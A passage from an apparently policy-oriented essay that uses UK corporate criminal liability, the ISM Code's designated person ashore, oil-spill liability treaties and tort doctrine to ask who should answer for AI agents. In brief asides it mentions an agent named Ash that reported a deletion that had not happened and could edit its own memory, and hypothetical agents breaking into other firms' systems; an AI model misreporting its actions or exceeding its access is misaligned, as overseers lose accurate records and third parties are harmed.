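The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 instead kept the requirement for a guilty individual but widened the group whose guilt counts. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that, from 26 December 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. The manager had to be acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The definition of a senior manager is close to the one in the 2007 Act. It depends on what a person does, not on their title, as Withers' *Crime and Policing Act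 2026 a significant expansion of corporate criminal liability* notes, so a company gains little by leaving its organisation chart vague.

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026, extended the rule from listed economic crimes to all offences. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company can be guilty even when it was the victim of its own manager's crime. Good compliance work may prevent an offence, but having had reasonable procedures in place is not a defence, as Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250*.

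The 2023 rule would not have affected the Herald case, because manslaughter is not an economic crime. The 2026 extension probably would not have changed the result either. It would have let prosecutors look below the board, perhaps to the superintendents ashore, and might have raised the question of whether a ship's master is senior enough. Douglas's *Master or Servant* examines that question in relation to corporate manslaughter. But prosecutors would still have needed a guilty individual, and Turner had found too little evidence against any of the senior defendants.

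Section 250 also cannot make a company guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, because the 2007 Act abolished that offence for companies and the section covers only offences that a company can commit as the main offender, according to Spencer West's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section would matter if the culprit were a middle manager. For example, if a senior superintendent had knowingly falsified passenger numbers, P&O could no longer avoid liability by arguing that this person was not its directing mind.

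Most harm done by AI agents will probably resemble the open doors more than the falsified numbers. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who gains unauthorised access to a computer commits an offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. If a company's agent breaks into another firm's systems and no senior manager meant it to, the company is not guilty under section 250, because no senior manager has committed the offence. The agent's own aims are irrelevant because it is not a senior manager. The 2007 Act has a more useful test, which is how the company organised the work, but it applies only when someone dies.

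The charge that Great Western Trains admitted may be a better model. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to run its business without exposing outsiders to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Associated Octel*, a 1994 case that the Law Commission discusses, the Court of Appeal held that work done by an outside contractor could count as part of the company's business. The company then had to show that it could not reasonably have prevented the accident. As in Lennard's case, the burden fell on the party that knew how it had organised the work. A similar offence for AI agents would put the burden on the deployer, which has the logs and set the permissions. The deployer could not meet that burden by pointing out that another firm had built the model.

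## The safety code that names a company and a person ashore

When the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, nobody at the company that ran it had overall responsibility for safety. In December 1987 the UK government proposed international rules under which companies running roll-on roll-off ferries would designate a person ashore to monitor the safety of their ships. Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, follows the proposal through the records of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping safety. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted rules on shore management to cover all ships. But in October 1988 an IMO working group rejected a designated senior manager, on the grounds that shipping companies varied so much that each should choose its own arrangements. In April 1989 the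 IMO's safety committee left any such person out of its guidelines, despite British objections.

By then the UK had written the role into its own law. Under regulations that Sharma describes, an owner had to designate someone to monitor each ship's operation, give that person enough authority and resources, and record their name in the ship's operations book. If a manager ran the ship instead, the manager had these duties under the 1988 regulations (BAILII, 1988).

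The rest of the world followed fairly soon, when the IMO adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in November 1993. The Code became mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in July 1998, and for most other large cargo ships in July 2002. It assigns the safety duties for each ship to one company, which must designate a person ashore.

### One company for each ship

Several firms may share the running of a ship, so the Code first settles which company has the safety duties. This is the owner, unless another firm has taken over operating the ship and agreed to take on *all* the duties in the Code. UK law calls the company with these duties the ISM company. A contract can transfer the role but can't split it or leave it vacant, so an owner who divides the work between two managers remains the ISM company if neither has accepted all the duties.

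If the ISM company is not the owner, the owner must tell the flag state who it is. The UK applies the Code through the *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026* (S.I. 2026/194). The draft that ministers sent to Parliament in January 2026 has no penalty for an owner who fails to report. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations* (2026) calls a criminal penalty disproportionate, because the company needs certificates to operate the ship and so already has a reason to identify itself.

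A similar rule could have helped Anthropic and Irregular, which misunderstood each other about the setup of their security tests. If one of them had needed to accept all the safety duties before the tests began, it would at least have had a strong reason to ask how the other had connected the machines. The all-or-nothing rule is harder to apply to a commercial agent, because a ship manager can inspect the whole ship, while a deployer can control the agent's permissions but usually can't inspect or retrain the model.

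### The written system and the master's authority

The ISM company must write and run a safety management system. The system must include a safety policy, instructions for the ship's main operations, defined levels of authority on ship and shore, emergency plans, and procedures for reporting accidents and breaches of the system. On a ferry, the instructions would cover closing the bow doors.

A breach of the system is a "non-conformity". It is major if it seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction. A company also commits a major non-conformity if it fails to implement one of the Code's requirements effectively and systematically, even without any particular danger on board, so an inspector can object to a badly run office before it causes an accident.

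Paragraph 5 of the Code requires the company's written system to state clearly that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution, and can ask the company for help. Without this, a company could write procedures so detailed that the master would follow them instead of using judgement. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, had urged the IMO in 1988 not to reduce the master's responsibility for safety. The Code kept the master in command and gave people ashore the separate job of supervision.

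### The designated person

Paragraph 4 requires the company to designate a person or persons ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. They monitor the safety of each ship's operation, including pollution prevention, and ensure the ship gets enough resources and support from shore. *Designated Person Ashore* (Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen, 2014) describes this role as a completely new element in a Code that otherwise closely resembles ISO 9000, a general quality management standard.

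A designated person can audit a ship, question its officers and take a complaint to the managing director, but cannot order the master to turn around. According to Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) guidance for domestic vessels, the designated person "does not overrule the master", who keeps the responsibility and authority to operate safely.

Direct access to top management matters most when the usual reporting line has failed. A designated person would have given Captain Blowers a way to bypass the managers who dismissed his request for a bow-door light.

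The Code requires each ship to have exactly one responsible company, but a company with a large fleet may designate several people. One person may also cover many ships and hold another job in the company. This is a useful precedent for AI agents, because one person could not follow thousands of copies of an agent, but the deployer could still be the one company answerable for all of them.

### Certificates and audits

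A company that operates UK ships needs a Document of Compliance, which certifies that it meets the Code. The Document covers only the ship types it lists. Each ship also needs a Safety Management Certificate, which a surveyor can approve only if the company holds a Document of Compliance. Both last up to five years. Surveyors check the company every year and the ship once between the second and third anniversaries of its certificate, and they can order extra checks at any time.

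Under the 2026 draft, an authority that suspends or cancels a company's Document must do the same to the certificates of the company's UK ships. The UK Government's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2014* left this to the authority's discretion. A company that neglects its office could therefore lose the use of ships that are in good order.

The company must also audit each ship internally once a year, and the designated person usually does this. Surveyors from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency may not visit some vessels for up to three years, which is partly why the agency's *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations* (2026) normally requires an emergency drill during the ship's audit.

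Three years would be far too long for AI agents, because a deployer can change an agent's model or permissions in an afternoon. The Code partly addresses this problem. When a ship changes flag or passes to a company that has not operated it before, the authorities can issue an interim certificate for up to six months, and extend it once by up to six more, while the company prepares for a full audit. A certificate for an AI agent could similarly lapse when the deployer replaced the model or gave the agent new powers, such as spending money.

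### Duties and penalties in UK law

The 2026 regulations came into force on 31 March. The agency's guidance describes the Code's requirements as unchanged, and the regulation numbers it cites match those in the January draft. The Department for Transport told Parliament that the offences mostly repeated those of 2014, with a new one for falsifying documents.

Regulation 11 of the UK Government's draft puts three duties on the designated person:

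- to monitor the safe and efficient operation of the ship, particularly safety and pollution prevention;
- to take the steps necessary to ensure compliance with the ship's safety management system;
- to ensure proper provision for the crew, equipment and maintenance that the ship needs to operate under that system.

This goes well beyond monitoring and reporting. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping (Safety Management) Regulations, 2003*, published on acts.co.za, also require the designated person to ensure compliance and proper provision. But someone who must ensure that a ship has enough crew needs influence over its budget, which other people normally control. The UK Government's 2014 regulations addressed this by making it an offence for the company not to give the designated person sufficient authority and resources. The 2026 draft has no separate offence of this kind, but it requires the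 company to comply with the whole Code, which includes a duty to support the designated person, so the protection probably survives, though less explicitly.

Regulations 24 and 25 of the draft set out the offences and penalties:

| Who | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ISM company | Comply with the Code and take all reasonable steps to have the ship operated according to its safety system | A fine |
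| Master | Operate the ship according to its safety system | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Designated person | The three duties in regulation 11 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Anyone | Not falsify certificates or knowingly or recklessly give false information for an audit | Six months in prison, a fine, or both |

Prison is possible only after conviction on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases. Under regulation 26, the accused has a defence to any charge in the table if they show that they took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence. The defence does not cover a company that operates a ship without the required certificates.

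Oddly, a designated person who fails to monitor a ship properly faces a longer maximum sentence than someone who forges its certificate.

The gap between the company and the two individuals is partly unavoidable, because nobody can imprison a company. But the draft creates no offence for a managing director who ignores a designated person's warning. Section 277 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 lets prosecutors charge a director whose neglect led to the company's offence, but since that offence carries only a fine, the director would apparently face only a fine too.

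Suppose a designated person learns that a ship is sailing with too few crew, and the managing director refuses to pay for more. The company saves the wages immediately and risks a fine later, while the designated person risks prison for no financial gain. The designated person's obvious protection is to send the managing director a dated letter that describes the danger and asks for more crew, which would be good evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

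The letter is useful to everyone else too, because the threat of punishment leads the designated person to inform the managing director, who can then no longer claim not to have known. However, the letter helps to protect the designated person whether or not anybody hires the extra crew, so the threat gives them less reason to keep asking for the crew once they have sent it. A court might decide that reasonable steps included going to the board or the flag state, but the draft does not specify this.

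The threat of prison is easier to justify for the master, who has the legal authority to refuse to sail, however hard it may be to use, than for the designated person, who can only ask someone else to act. If lawmakers want to keep a prison sentence for the designated person, it would be fairer to expose the senior manager who rejects a warning to the same sentence, because that manager is usually the one who could have fixed the problem.

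### The Terry Siete

Prosecutors have used these powers against a designated person. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Breach of ISM Code* (2013) describes the case of the Terry Siete, a Panamanian-registered ship owned by PM Shipping International of Santander, Spain. On 19 June 2012 an inspector from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency boarded the ship at Portland, on the south coast of England, and found that people were entering its ballast tanks without proper procedures.

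A ballast tank is an enclosed space that holds water to keep the ship stable. The air inside can contain too little oxygen to breathe, so somebody must test it before anyone goes in. The inspector served the master with a notice requiring the crew to follow the correct procedure.

The inspector came back on 20 August, checked the ship's documents, reports and permits, and found that people had again entered the tanks without a valid certificate that the air was free of gas. The designated person, Luis Monton, had been on board when this happened.

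Both Monton and the company pleaded guilty to breaching the 1998 ISM regulations then in force. Monton was sentenced first, to a fine of £1,000 and £500 in costs. In March 2013 magistrates in Southampton fined the company £5,000, with costs of £6,652.50. The chairman of the bench described "a pattern of deceit to cover up defects" and a wilful disregard for the safety of the crew and outside workers.

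The company's fine looks small given those words, but magistrates could then usually impose no more than £5,000 for a single offence. That limit no longer applies in England and Wales. Still, the total of £11,652.50 is modest for a company that operates ships, and probably less than many firms would spend preparing for an audit.

Individuals can end up paying more than companies. HM Coastguard's *Captain of Russian oil tanker fined over £25,000 over safety failures* (2018) reports that in June 2018 magistrates in Hull fined the master of the Tecoil Polaris £1,400 for breaching the Code and ordered him to pay £24,361.99 in costs. His total bill was more than twice PM Shipping's. A government press release, *Threat of legal action leads to payment of fine over Humber incident*, reports that the master and the company paid their fines after being warned that they could otherwise lose the ship.

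The Terry Siete case shows that a designated person can face legal liability, but it is a limited precedent. Monton was on the ship while people were entering the tanks, so he was in a much worse position than a designated person in an office who had received no report. Because he pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide how much a designated person must do to have taken reasonable steps.

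### Whether the role works

Sollien and colleagues interviewed four designated persons, all former captains. Two worked for the same tanker company, one for a ferry operator and one for a dry-cargo firm. The researchers also spoke to a specialist on the Code and a representative of a classification society, contacted marine insurers and read accident reports.

All four designated persons had direct access to top management and believed it took their reports seriously. They said they could order safety equipment and training materials if they could justify the cost. They were willing to go over the head of the technical department, which looks after the ships' maintenance, but regarded this as drastic and would try to solve the problem with the department first. All thought they could become scapegoats if they had been negligent, but they felt comfortable in the job, and none had bought personal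 liability insurance.

This is weak evidence that the role works. The four were describing their own jobs and employers, and designated persons who had fallen out with management might well have left. The study did not measure accidents, so it can't show whether a good designated person makes a ship safer. It does suggest that the risk of prosecution had not frightened experienced captains away from the job, at least at these companies.

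Surveyors from the classification society DNV GL, who audit ships on behalf of governments, found errors that designated persons should have caught in their own internal audits. It was also not uncommon for them to meet designated persons who hardly had the recommended qualifications. The IMO's guidance accepts a relevant degree, an officer's certificate with sea experience, or other education together with at least three years in senior ship management. These standards are not especially demanding for someone who is supposed to challenge a captain and a managing director.

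Accident investigators seem to have paid little attention to the designated person. The study lists nine accidents between 2006 and 2012 in which the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch examined the company's safety system but did not specifically mention the role. After the Full City ran aground in Norway and leaked about 300 tonnes of fuel oil, a court sentenced the master to six months in prison and the third officer to two. The investigators' report did not discuss the designated person either.

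Sollien and colleagues take this as a sign that designated persons are no more exposed than other employees on shore. But it also means the investigators missed a chance to test the role by asking what the designated person knew before each accident, whom they told, and how that person responded.

The study's most important criticism is that the Code does not define "top management". At V.Ships Norway, a ship management company, the designated person reported to a safety and quality director and could also go directly to the managing director. The study's chart of that company also shows a route past the managing director to the board, which the Code does not require. At Color Line Marine, the ferry operator, the designated person was further from the technical inspectors and closer to the managing director, though that closeness is little help if the managing director is the one ignoring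 the problem.

This vagueness comes partly from the argument that defeated the British proposal in 1988, that companies are too varied for one management structure to suit them all. That is a good reason not to prescribe an organisation chart, but every company has someone who can overrule the managing director or, in a one-person business, is the managing director. The Code could have required access to that person without dictating anything else.

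### Knowledge and paperwork

The designated person may be most valuable in preventing senior managers from denying what they knew. In *The Marion*, the managing director's ignorance did not save the owners, but they had the burden of proof. A prosecutor who has to prove what a senior manager knew will find it much harder without a document. A designated person's written report can be that document, with a date and the name of the recipient.

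Knowledge that stays with the designated person is less useful, because under the directing-mind test a safety officer in the middle of the organisation would usually be too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring that the designated person have access to top management, and UK law does so by punishing a designated person who neglects to monitor the ship. Together, these rules make it risky for the designated person to keep quiet and difficult for the directors to remain ignorant.

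But the same records can discourage honesty. Sollien and colleagues point out that before the Code, an owner could keep sensitive safety information private. Now external auditors can read the internal audit reports, and investigators and courts can ask for them after an accident. Internal audits lack the protection that the Prestige investigators sought for their report, so a designated person who writes down a serious problem may be creating evidence against themselves and the company.

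Sollien and colleagues describe how this could go wrong when a designated person finds a major non-conformity shortly before a ship is due to leave port. That person would be unlikely to report it formally without first consulting senior management. Management could agree to "demote" it to an ordinary non-conformity to avoid a detention, and the ship would sail with the defect uncorrected and its seriousness understated in the records. Direct access to top management does harm here because it gives managers a chance to change the report.

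Critics worry that the system can turn into paper compliance, where a company keeps its manuals and checklists in order while the crew works much as before. The surveyors' findings about missed errors partly support this. The Terry Siete case supports it too, since the company's designated person was on board and his presence did not stop anyone from entering the tanks.

But the inspector also caught them through the paperwork. The permits and reports showed that a required certificate was missing, so nobody needed to have watched the tank entries. A company can still forge its records, but it must keep the forgeries consistent with one another and rely on everyone who signed them. On balance, the Code's records seem worth having, mainly because they let an outsider check what happened, and much less because filling them in makes the crew safer.

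AI agents should make this part of the job easier, because an agent's software can log every action automatically. A designated person would not have to depend on a tired officer to fill in a form. They would still need help finding the few important entries among millions, and they would need to know that the agent could not edit the log. Ash, the agent in the mail-server case, could edit its own memory and reported a deletion that had not happened.

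Getting someone to act on the designated person's findings is the harder problem. A deployer could appoint a conscientious monitor and provide excellent logs, but still let a sales director decide whether to act on the monitor's warnings. A rule for AI agents should therefore also name the person who receives the warnings, and give that person the power to suspend the agent and a duty to explain in writing any decision to leave it running.

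## How claims are channelled to the registered owner

The ISM Code makes a company responsible for keeping each ship safe and requires a person ashore to monitor it, but a separate international treaty determines who pays for oil spills from tankers. The treaty makes the registered owner pay, even if it did nothing wrong. The registered owner is the person or company entered as owner in a ship register. It is often a company that owns one ship and does little else, while a manager runs the ship and a charterer chooses its voyages. Lawyers call the treaty's rule channelling because it directs all claims for one type of harm to one party and bars them against others.

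### One payer for a tanker spill

The treaty is the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, whose text appears in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). It imposes strict liability, so a claimant must show that oil from the ship caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The owner avoids liability only by proving one of a few causes, such as war, an exceptional and irresistible natural event, or sabotage by an outsider that wholly caused the damage. The master's negligence and a rusty hull are not defences. The owner may pay less, or nothing, to a victim who helped to cause the spill.

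The Convention then bars pollution claims against nearly everyone else involved with the ship. It protects the crew, the owner's other employees and agents, the pilot, anyone else who performs services for the ship, and any charterer, manager or operator. It also protects salvors, who might otherwise hesitate to approach a leaking tanker. The bar applies to claims "under this Convention or otherwise", so a fishing business cannot avoid it by suing the manager for ordinary negligence.

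People on the list lose their protection if the damage resulted from their own act or omission and they intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that such damage would probably result. This exception allowed a Spanish court to order the master of the Prestige to pay compensation.

Channelling determines only whom the victims can sue. The owner can still try to recover the compensation it paid from a manager or shipyard that was at fault, and a prosecutor can still charge the master.

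Channelling claims to the owner would help victims little if the owner had no money, so a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and a certificate on board to prove it. States that have joined the Convention must enforce this for every such ship that uses their ports, including ships registered elsewhere. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner has gone bankrupt or stopped paying premiums.

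The owner's liability is capped, but victims can claim losses above the cap from an international fund. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the fund. Together, the owner and the fund pay up to 203 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. That is about $284 million at the rate of $1.40 used in a UK P&I Club example. States can also join a supplementary fund, which raises the total to 750 million SDR. According to IOPC Funds, the funds had paid out about $1 billion for nearly 160 incidents by 2025.

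### Bunker oil

Ships other than tankers also spill oil, because they carry it as fuel. The Bunkers Convention, which covers these spills, was adopted in 2001 and came into force in November 2008, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Bunker Oil Pollution Damage (BUNKER)*. It differs from the tanker rules by defining "shipowner" to include the registered owner, the manager, the operator and the bareboat charterer, who leases a ship without a crew and runs it much as an owner would. All of them are strictly liable, and a victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

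Only the registered owner has to buy the insurance, though. Thommessen's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Bunker Oil Pollution Damage* explains that this requirement applies to ships of more than 1,000 gross tons, which must carry an insurance certificate. Victims can again claim directly from the insurer. The Bunkers Convention therefore gives them a named, insured payer without protecting the companies that run the ship from liability. This weakens the argument that victims get paid quickly only if everyone except the owner is immune.

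The Bunkers Convention sets no liability cap of its own and relies on general limitation rules, which differ between countries. *Pushing the limits* (Carey, 2024) describes the effect in Mauritius, where the bulk carrier Wakashio ran aground in July 2020 and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The ship had compulsory insurance for 46.5 million SDR, but Mauritius had joined only the older version of the limitation treaty, which capped claims at about 13 million SDR, less than a third of the insurance. A court sentenced the captain and chief officer to 16 months in prison.

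### The cap for a ship of 50,000 tons

The 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims and its 1996 Protocol set the general rules for capping liability. They let owners, charterers, managers, operators and salvors limit what they owe under other laws for deaths, injuries and damage connected with a ship, but do not themselves make anyone liable. They exclude claims under the Civil Liability Convention because that treaty has its own cap.

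The cap rises with gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* gives the rates in force since June 2015. For property claims against a ship of 50,000 gross tons, they work out as follows:

| Tonnage band | Calculation | Amount (SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tons | Fixed sum | 1,510,000 |
| 2,001 to 30,000 tons | 28,000 × 604 | 16,912,000 |
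| 30,001 to 50,000 tons | 20,000 × 453 | 9,060,000 |
| Total | | 27,482,000 |

The third band continues to 70,000 tons, and each ton above that adds 302 SDR. At $1.40 per SDR, the total is about $38.5 million. If the ship did $200 million of damage to a port, the claimants would share the $38.5 million in proportion to their losses and recover about 19% of them. Deaths and injuries have a separate cap that is twice as high.

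Lord Denning, an English judge, conceded in a case about a tug that "limitation of liability is not a matter of justice". Defenders of limited liability usually point to insurance. Carey argues that without a cap, owners might be unable to buy cover, or might pay so much for it that shipped goods would cost more. This is a reasonable argument for having some cap, but it doesn't justify any particular figure, and tonnage is a crude guide to how much harm a ship can do.

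### Losing the cap

Under the older privity test, owners who wanted to cap their liability had to prove that they were not at fault. Under the 1976 Convention, to defeat the cap, the claimant must prove that the loss resulted from the "personal act or omission" of the party seeking it, and that this party intended the loss or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result".

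English courts apply this test strictly. In *The Leerort*, the Court of Appeal thought that a reckless party must have foreseen the very loss that occurred, not just that type of loss. In *The MSC Rosa M*, a judge required the company's alter ego, or directing mind, to have actual knowledge, and held that turning a blind eye was not enough. By Carey's count, claimants had relied on the test successfully in only two cases. In one, the owner was also the skipper and had steered against the traffic in the Dover Strait. In the other, the owner's alter ego had asked the crew to sink the ship.

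In 2021 the IMO's Assembly adopted a resolution describing the cap as "virtually unbreakable". The resolution also makes the conduct of the master, crew and other employees irrelevant to whether the cap can be broken. The company would therefore not normally lose its cap because of what a designated person knew, but it could if that person had reported it to the managing director.

Suppose a designated person reports that the frames in a ballast tank are so corroded that the hull will probably fail in a winter storm. The managing director reads the report and sends the ship into the Bay of Biscay in December. The decision to sail is the managing director's personal act, and the report is evidence of what the managing director knew. A report that listed only "corrosion, repairs due" would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show that the managing director knew the defect would probably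 sink the ship. If the report never left the technical department, the liability cap would very likely still apply.

The test therefore gives managers a reason to prefer vague reports. On a managed ship, the report would usually go to the manager's directors, and it might remove the manager's liability cap but not the registered owner's.

Even a claimant who defeats the owner's liability cap may gain little. Under the Civil Liability Convention, the insurer can still rely on the cap after the owner has lost it, and owes nothing if it proves that the owner's wilful misconduct caused the damage. The claimant could be left with an unlimited claim against a company whose only ship has sunk.

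### The Erika

On 12 December 1999 the tanker Erika broke up and sank about 30 nautical miles off Brittany, carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast. The judgment of the Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for criminal cases, describes each company's role. Tevere Shipping, a Maltese company, owned the ship. Selmont, in the Bahamas, handled its commercial business, and Panship Management looked after maintenance, certificates and crew. The Italian classification society RINA certified the ship. The oil company Total owned the cargo and had arranged the voyage through subsidiaries and brokers.

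According to the insurer ITIC, experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks, which they thought RINA should have detected in its 1999 surveys. The owner's liability cap was €12,843,484 (IOPC Funds, 2019), about a tenth of the €129.7 million paid in compensation.

Prosecutors charged many of those involved with causing pollution. The trial court acquitted the master but convicted Total, RINA, the head of Panship and the man who controlled Tevere. Fines were €375,000 for each company and €75,000 for each individual. The harder question was whether the victims could also claim damages from these four, despite channelling. The Court of Appeal in 2010 and the Cour de cassation in 2012 reasoned differently:

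| Defendant | Court of Appeal | Cour de cassation |
|---|---|---|
| Tevere's controller | On the protected list as the owner's agent, but reckless | Agreed |
| Head of Panship | Not on the list | On the list as the manager's agent, but reckless |
| RINA | Not on the list, because it certified ships on behalf of a state | On the list as a provider of services to the ship, but reckless |
| Total | On the list as the real charterer, and only careless | On the list, but reckless |

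The Cour de cassation read the protected list broadly, then used the exception to deny protection to everyone on it. It held that the fault behind the criminal convictions of RINA and the head of Panship also amounted to recklessness under the Convention.

Total was the most difficult case. It had not followed its own procedure for inspecting tankers before hiring them, known as vetting. According to the finding summarised in the CML CMI Database, a proper inspection would have revealed the ship's weaknesses and shown that it was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy periods. The Court of Appeal had considered Total negligent but unaware that pollution would probably follow. The Cour de cassation disagreed and removed Total's protection.

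The ruling stretches the wording of the exception. If an inspection *would have* revealed the weaknesses, Total presumably did not know about them. The best defence of the ruling is that an oil company knows why it inspects old tankers, so one that ignores its own rules accepts the danger. But that comes close to treating what Total should have known as something it did know. An English court following *The MSC Rosa M* would probably have protected Total.

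The ruling did not settle how the parties should divide the costs. IOPC Funds reports that the international fund, the owner's insurer, RINA and Total had already agreed in October 2011 to drop all claims against one another.

### What victims gain and lose

The criminal case took almost thirteen years. Victims who claimed from the insurer and the fund did not have to wait for it or prove fault, a large advantage for a hotel or an oyster farm that has lost a season's income. But settling could prevent a victim from claiming more later. Brittany's regional council accepted about €704,000 from the fund and then claimed about €2.6 million more for material losses. The Cour de cassation upheld a ruling that the settlement had ended that claim against everyone.

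The effect on safety is more worrying. An investor who puts each ship in a separate company risks little more than the ship and the premiums, and a manager who saves money on steel may never be sued by the victims. The owner could sue the manager afterwards, but this is unlikely if the same person controls both. Insurers have better reasons to sue, and can charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them. However, they depend largely on surveys, and the Erika had certificates that looked valid even though its tanks were corroded.

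Compulsory insurance and direct claims seem worth copying for AI agents. The immunity for managers and charterers is much less attractive, because a developer or deployer could put each agent in a company with no assets and leave only that company liable. Requiring insurance from one named company, while still allowing claims against the others involved, would avoid much of this problem.

Any international version could take a long time. Countries first agreed a similar treaty for hazardous cargoes in 1996 and revised it in 2010. Bureau Veritas' *IMO LEGAL COMMITTEE 113th (LEG 113) Summary Report* (2026) gives 30 November 2027 as the earliest date the treaty could come into force.

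### Ships without crews

Carey's main concern is that the 1976 Convention may not cap the liability of the companies that will run autonomous ships. In *The Stema Barge II*, the English Court of Appeal held in 2021 that an "operator" must have some management and control of the ship, and that operating its machinery is not enough. A remote control centre might fail this test. Carey thinks software suppliers fall outside the Convention because they do not control the ship and the owner is not responsible for them. Claimants would then have good reason to sue the supplier, whose liability would be uncapped.

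They may also find it harder to sue the owner. Liability for collisions depends on fault, and Carey thinks it impossible to find an owner at fault when AI makes the decisions, unless the owner failed to take proper care to make the ship seaworthy. That exception could cover many failures, such as installing untested software or ignoring reports of near misses. Carey also worries that nobody could prove an AI system intended a loss, but the test for losing the cap concerns the owner's or operator's intentions, not the software's.

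Carey's analysis is stronger on faults that affect many ships at once. The liability cap applies separately to each "distinct occasion" on which claims arise. Suppose a faulty update at a control centre runs two ships aground, and one causes a major spill while the other only needs a tow. Carey thinks each grounding would probably count as a distinct occasion, with a separate cap based on that ship's tonnage. If so, the spill's victims could not claim against the unused part of the other ship's cap, even though the same update caused both accidents.

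Carey would extend the right to limit liability to remote control centres, arguing that a capped claim someone can pay is better than an unlimited claim against an insolvent company. But the 1976 Convention does not itself require anyone to buy insurance, so extending the right would cap claims without ensuring that the centres could pay them. It would be better to give the cap only to centres that carry insurance and accept direct claims against their insurers.

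AI agents raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one faulty model update could affect thousands of deployers in an afternoon. A cap on liability for agents would also need a measure of size other than tonnage, and the obvious candidates, such as a deployer's revenue or the number of copies running, are poor guides to how much harm one agent can do.

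## Tort law when several people share control

A treaty channels claims for tanker spills to the registered owner, but no treaty does this for AI agents. People harmed by an agent must therefore rely mostly on tort, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract. Judges have long dealt with accidents in which several people had some control, and their rules for crane drivers, swimming teachers, harbour pilots and surgeons differ on what matters most. Those differences help in deciding who should pay for an agent's mistakes.

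### Employers and employees

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated the English test for vicarious liability, which holds employers legally responsible for their employees' wrongs. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee or in a relationship much like employment. The claimant must also show that the wrong was so closely connected with the authorised work that a court can fairly treat it as part of the job.

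Forbidding an act rarely protects an employer from liability when an employee does it on the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a company had given its bus drivers printed cards telling them not to race or obstruct rival buses. A driver pulled across the road in front of a rival anyway, and the company was liable because he was doing his job, though badly. But in *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, and the supermarket was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a vendetta against it rather than doing his job.

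An AI agent that breaks a rule while working on its task is much more like the bus driver than the auditor. Having told the agent to stay out of other companies' systems would therefore do little to protect a deployer from liability.

An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Businesses are also not normally liable for wrongs by independent contractors. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the bank was not liable for alleged assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account. A firm that rents an agent could argue that the supplier is its independent contractor.

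### The borrowed worker

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), the Board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver carelessly injured a man checking cargo. The hire contract called the driver the stevedores' servant, but the Board paid him and could dismiss him.

The House of Lords asked who was entitled to tell the crane driver how to do the work. The stevedores who had borrowed him could tell him what to lift and where to put it, but not how to handle the crane, and he testified that he took no orders from anybody. The Board, his permanent employer, remained liable. A permanent employer has a heavy burden to shift liability to the borrower, and a contract between the two firms does not decide whom the victim can sue.

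This distinction fits AI agents fairly well. A user usually tells an agent what to do, while the training provided by the developer and the permissions set by the deployer largely determine how the agent does it. The test would therefore favour holding the developer or deployer liable rather than the user, but it would not determine which of the two.

For a long time, English judges assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's negligence. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005). A fitter's mate had crawled through ducting in a factory and broken a sprinkler system, causing a flood. One firm had supplied the mate and the fitter he worked with, and another had a supervisor on site. The fitter and the supervisor could each have stopped him, and the court held both firms liable and split the cost equally between them.

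Lord Justice May based liability on the shared right to control the worker, whereas Lord Justice Rix asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that both should be liable for his actions. The Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in 2012. His approach also seems better for AI agents, because nobody controls most of their individual actions. An agent that handles a shop's customers while running on a developer's servers is fairly literally part of both businesses.

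### Duties that a contractor cannot take over

Some duties remain with a party even after it hires a competent contractor to do the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless.

Lord Sumption set out the conditions for this kind of duty. The victim must be vulnerable or dependent, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant provides that care. The defendant must have handed part of this protective duty to a contractor, who then performed it carelessly.

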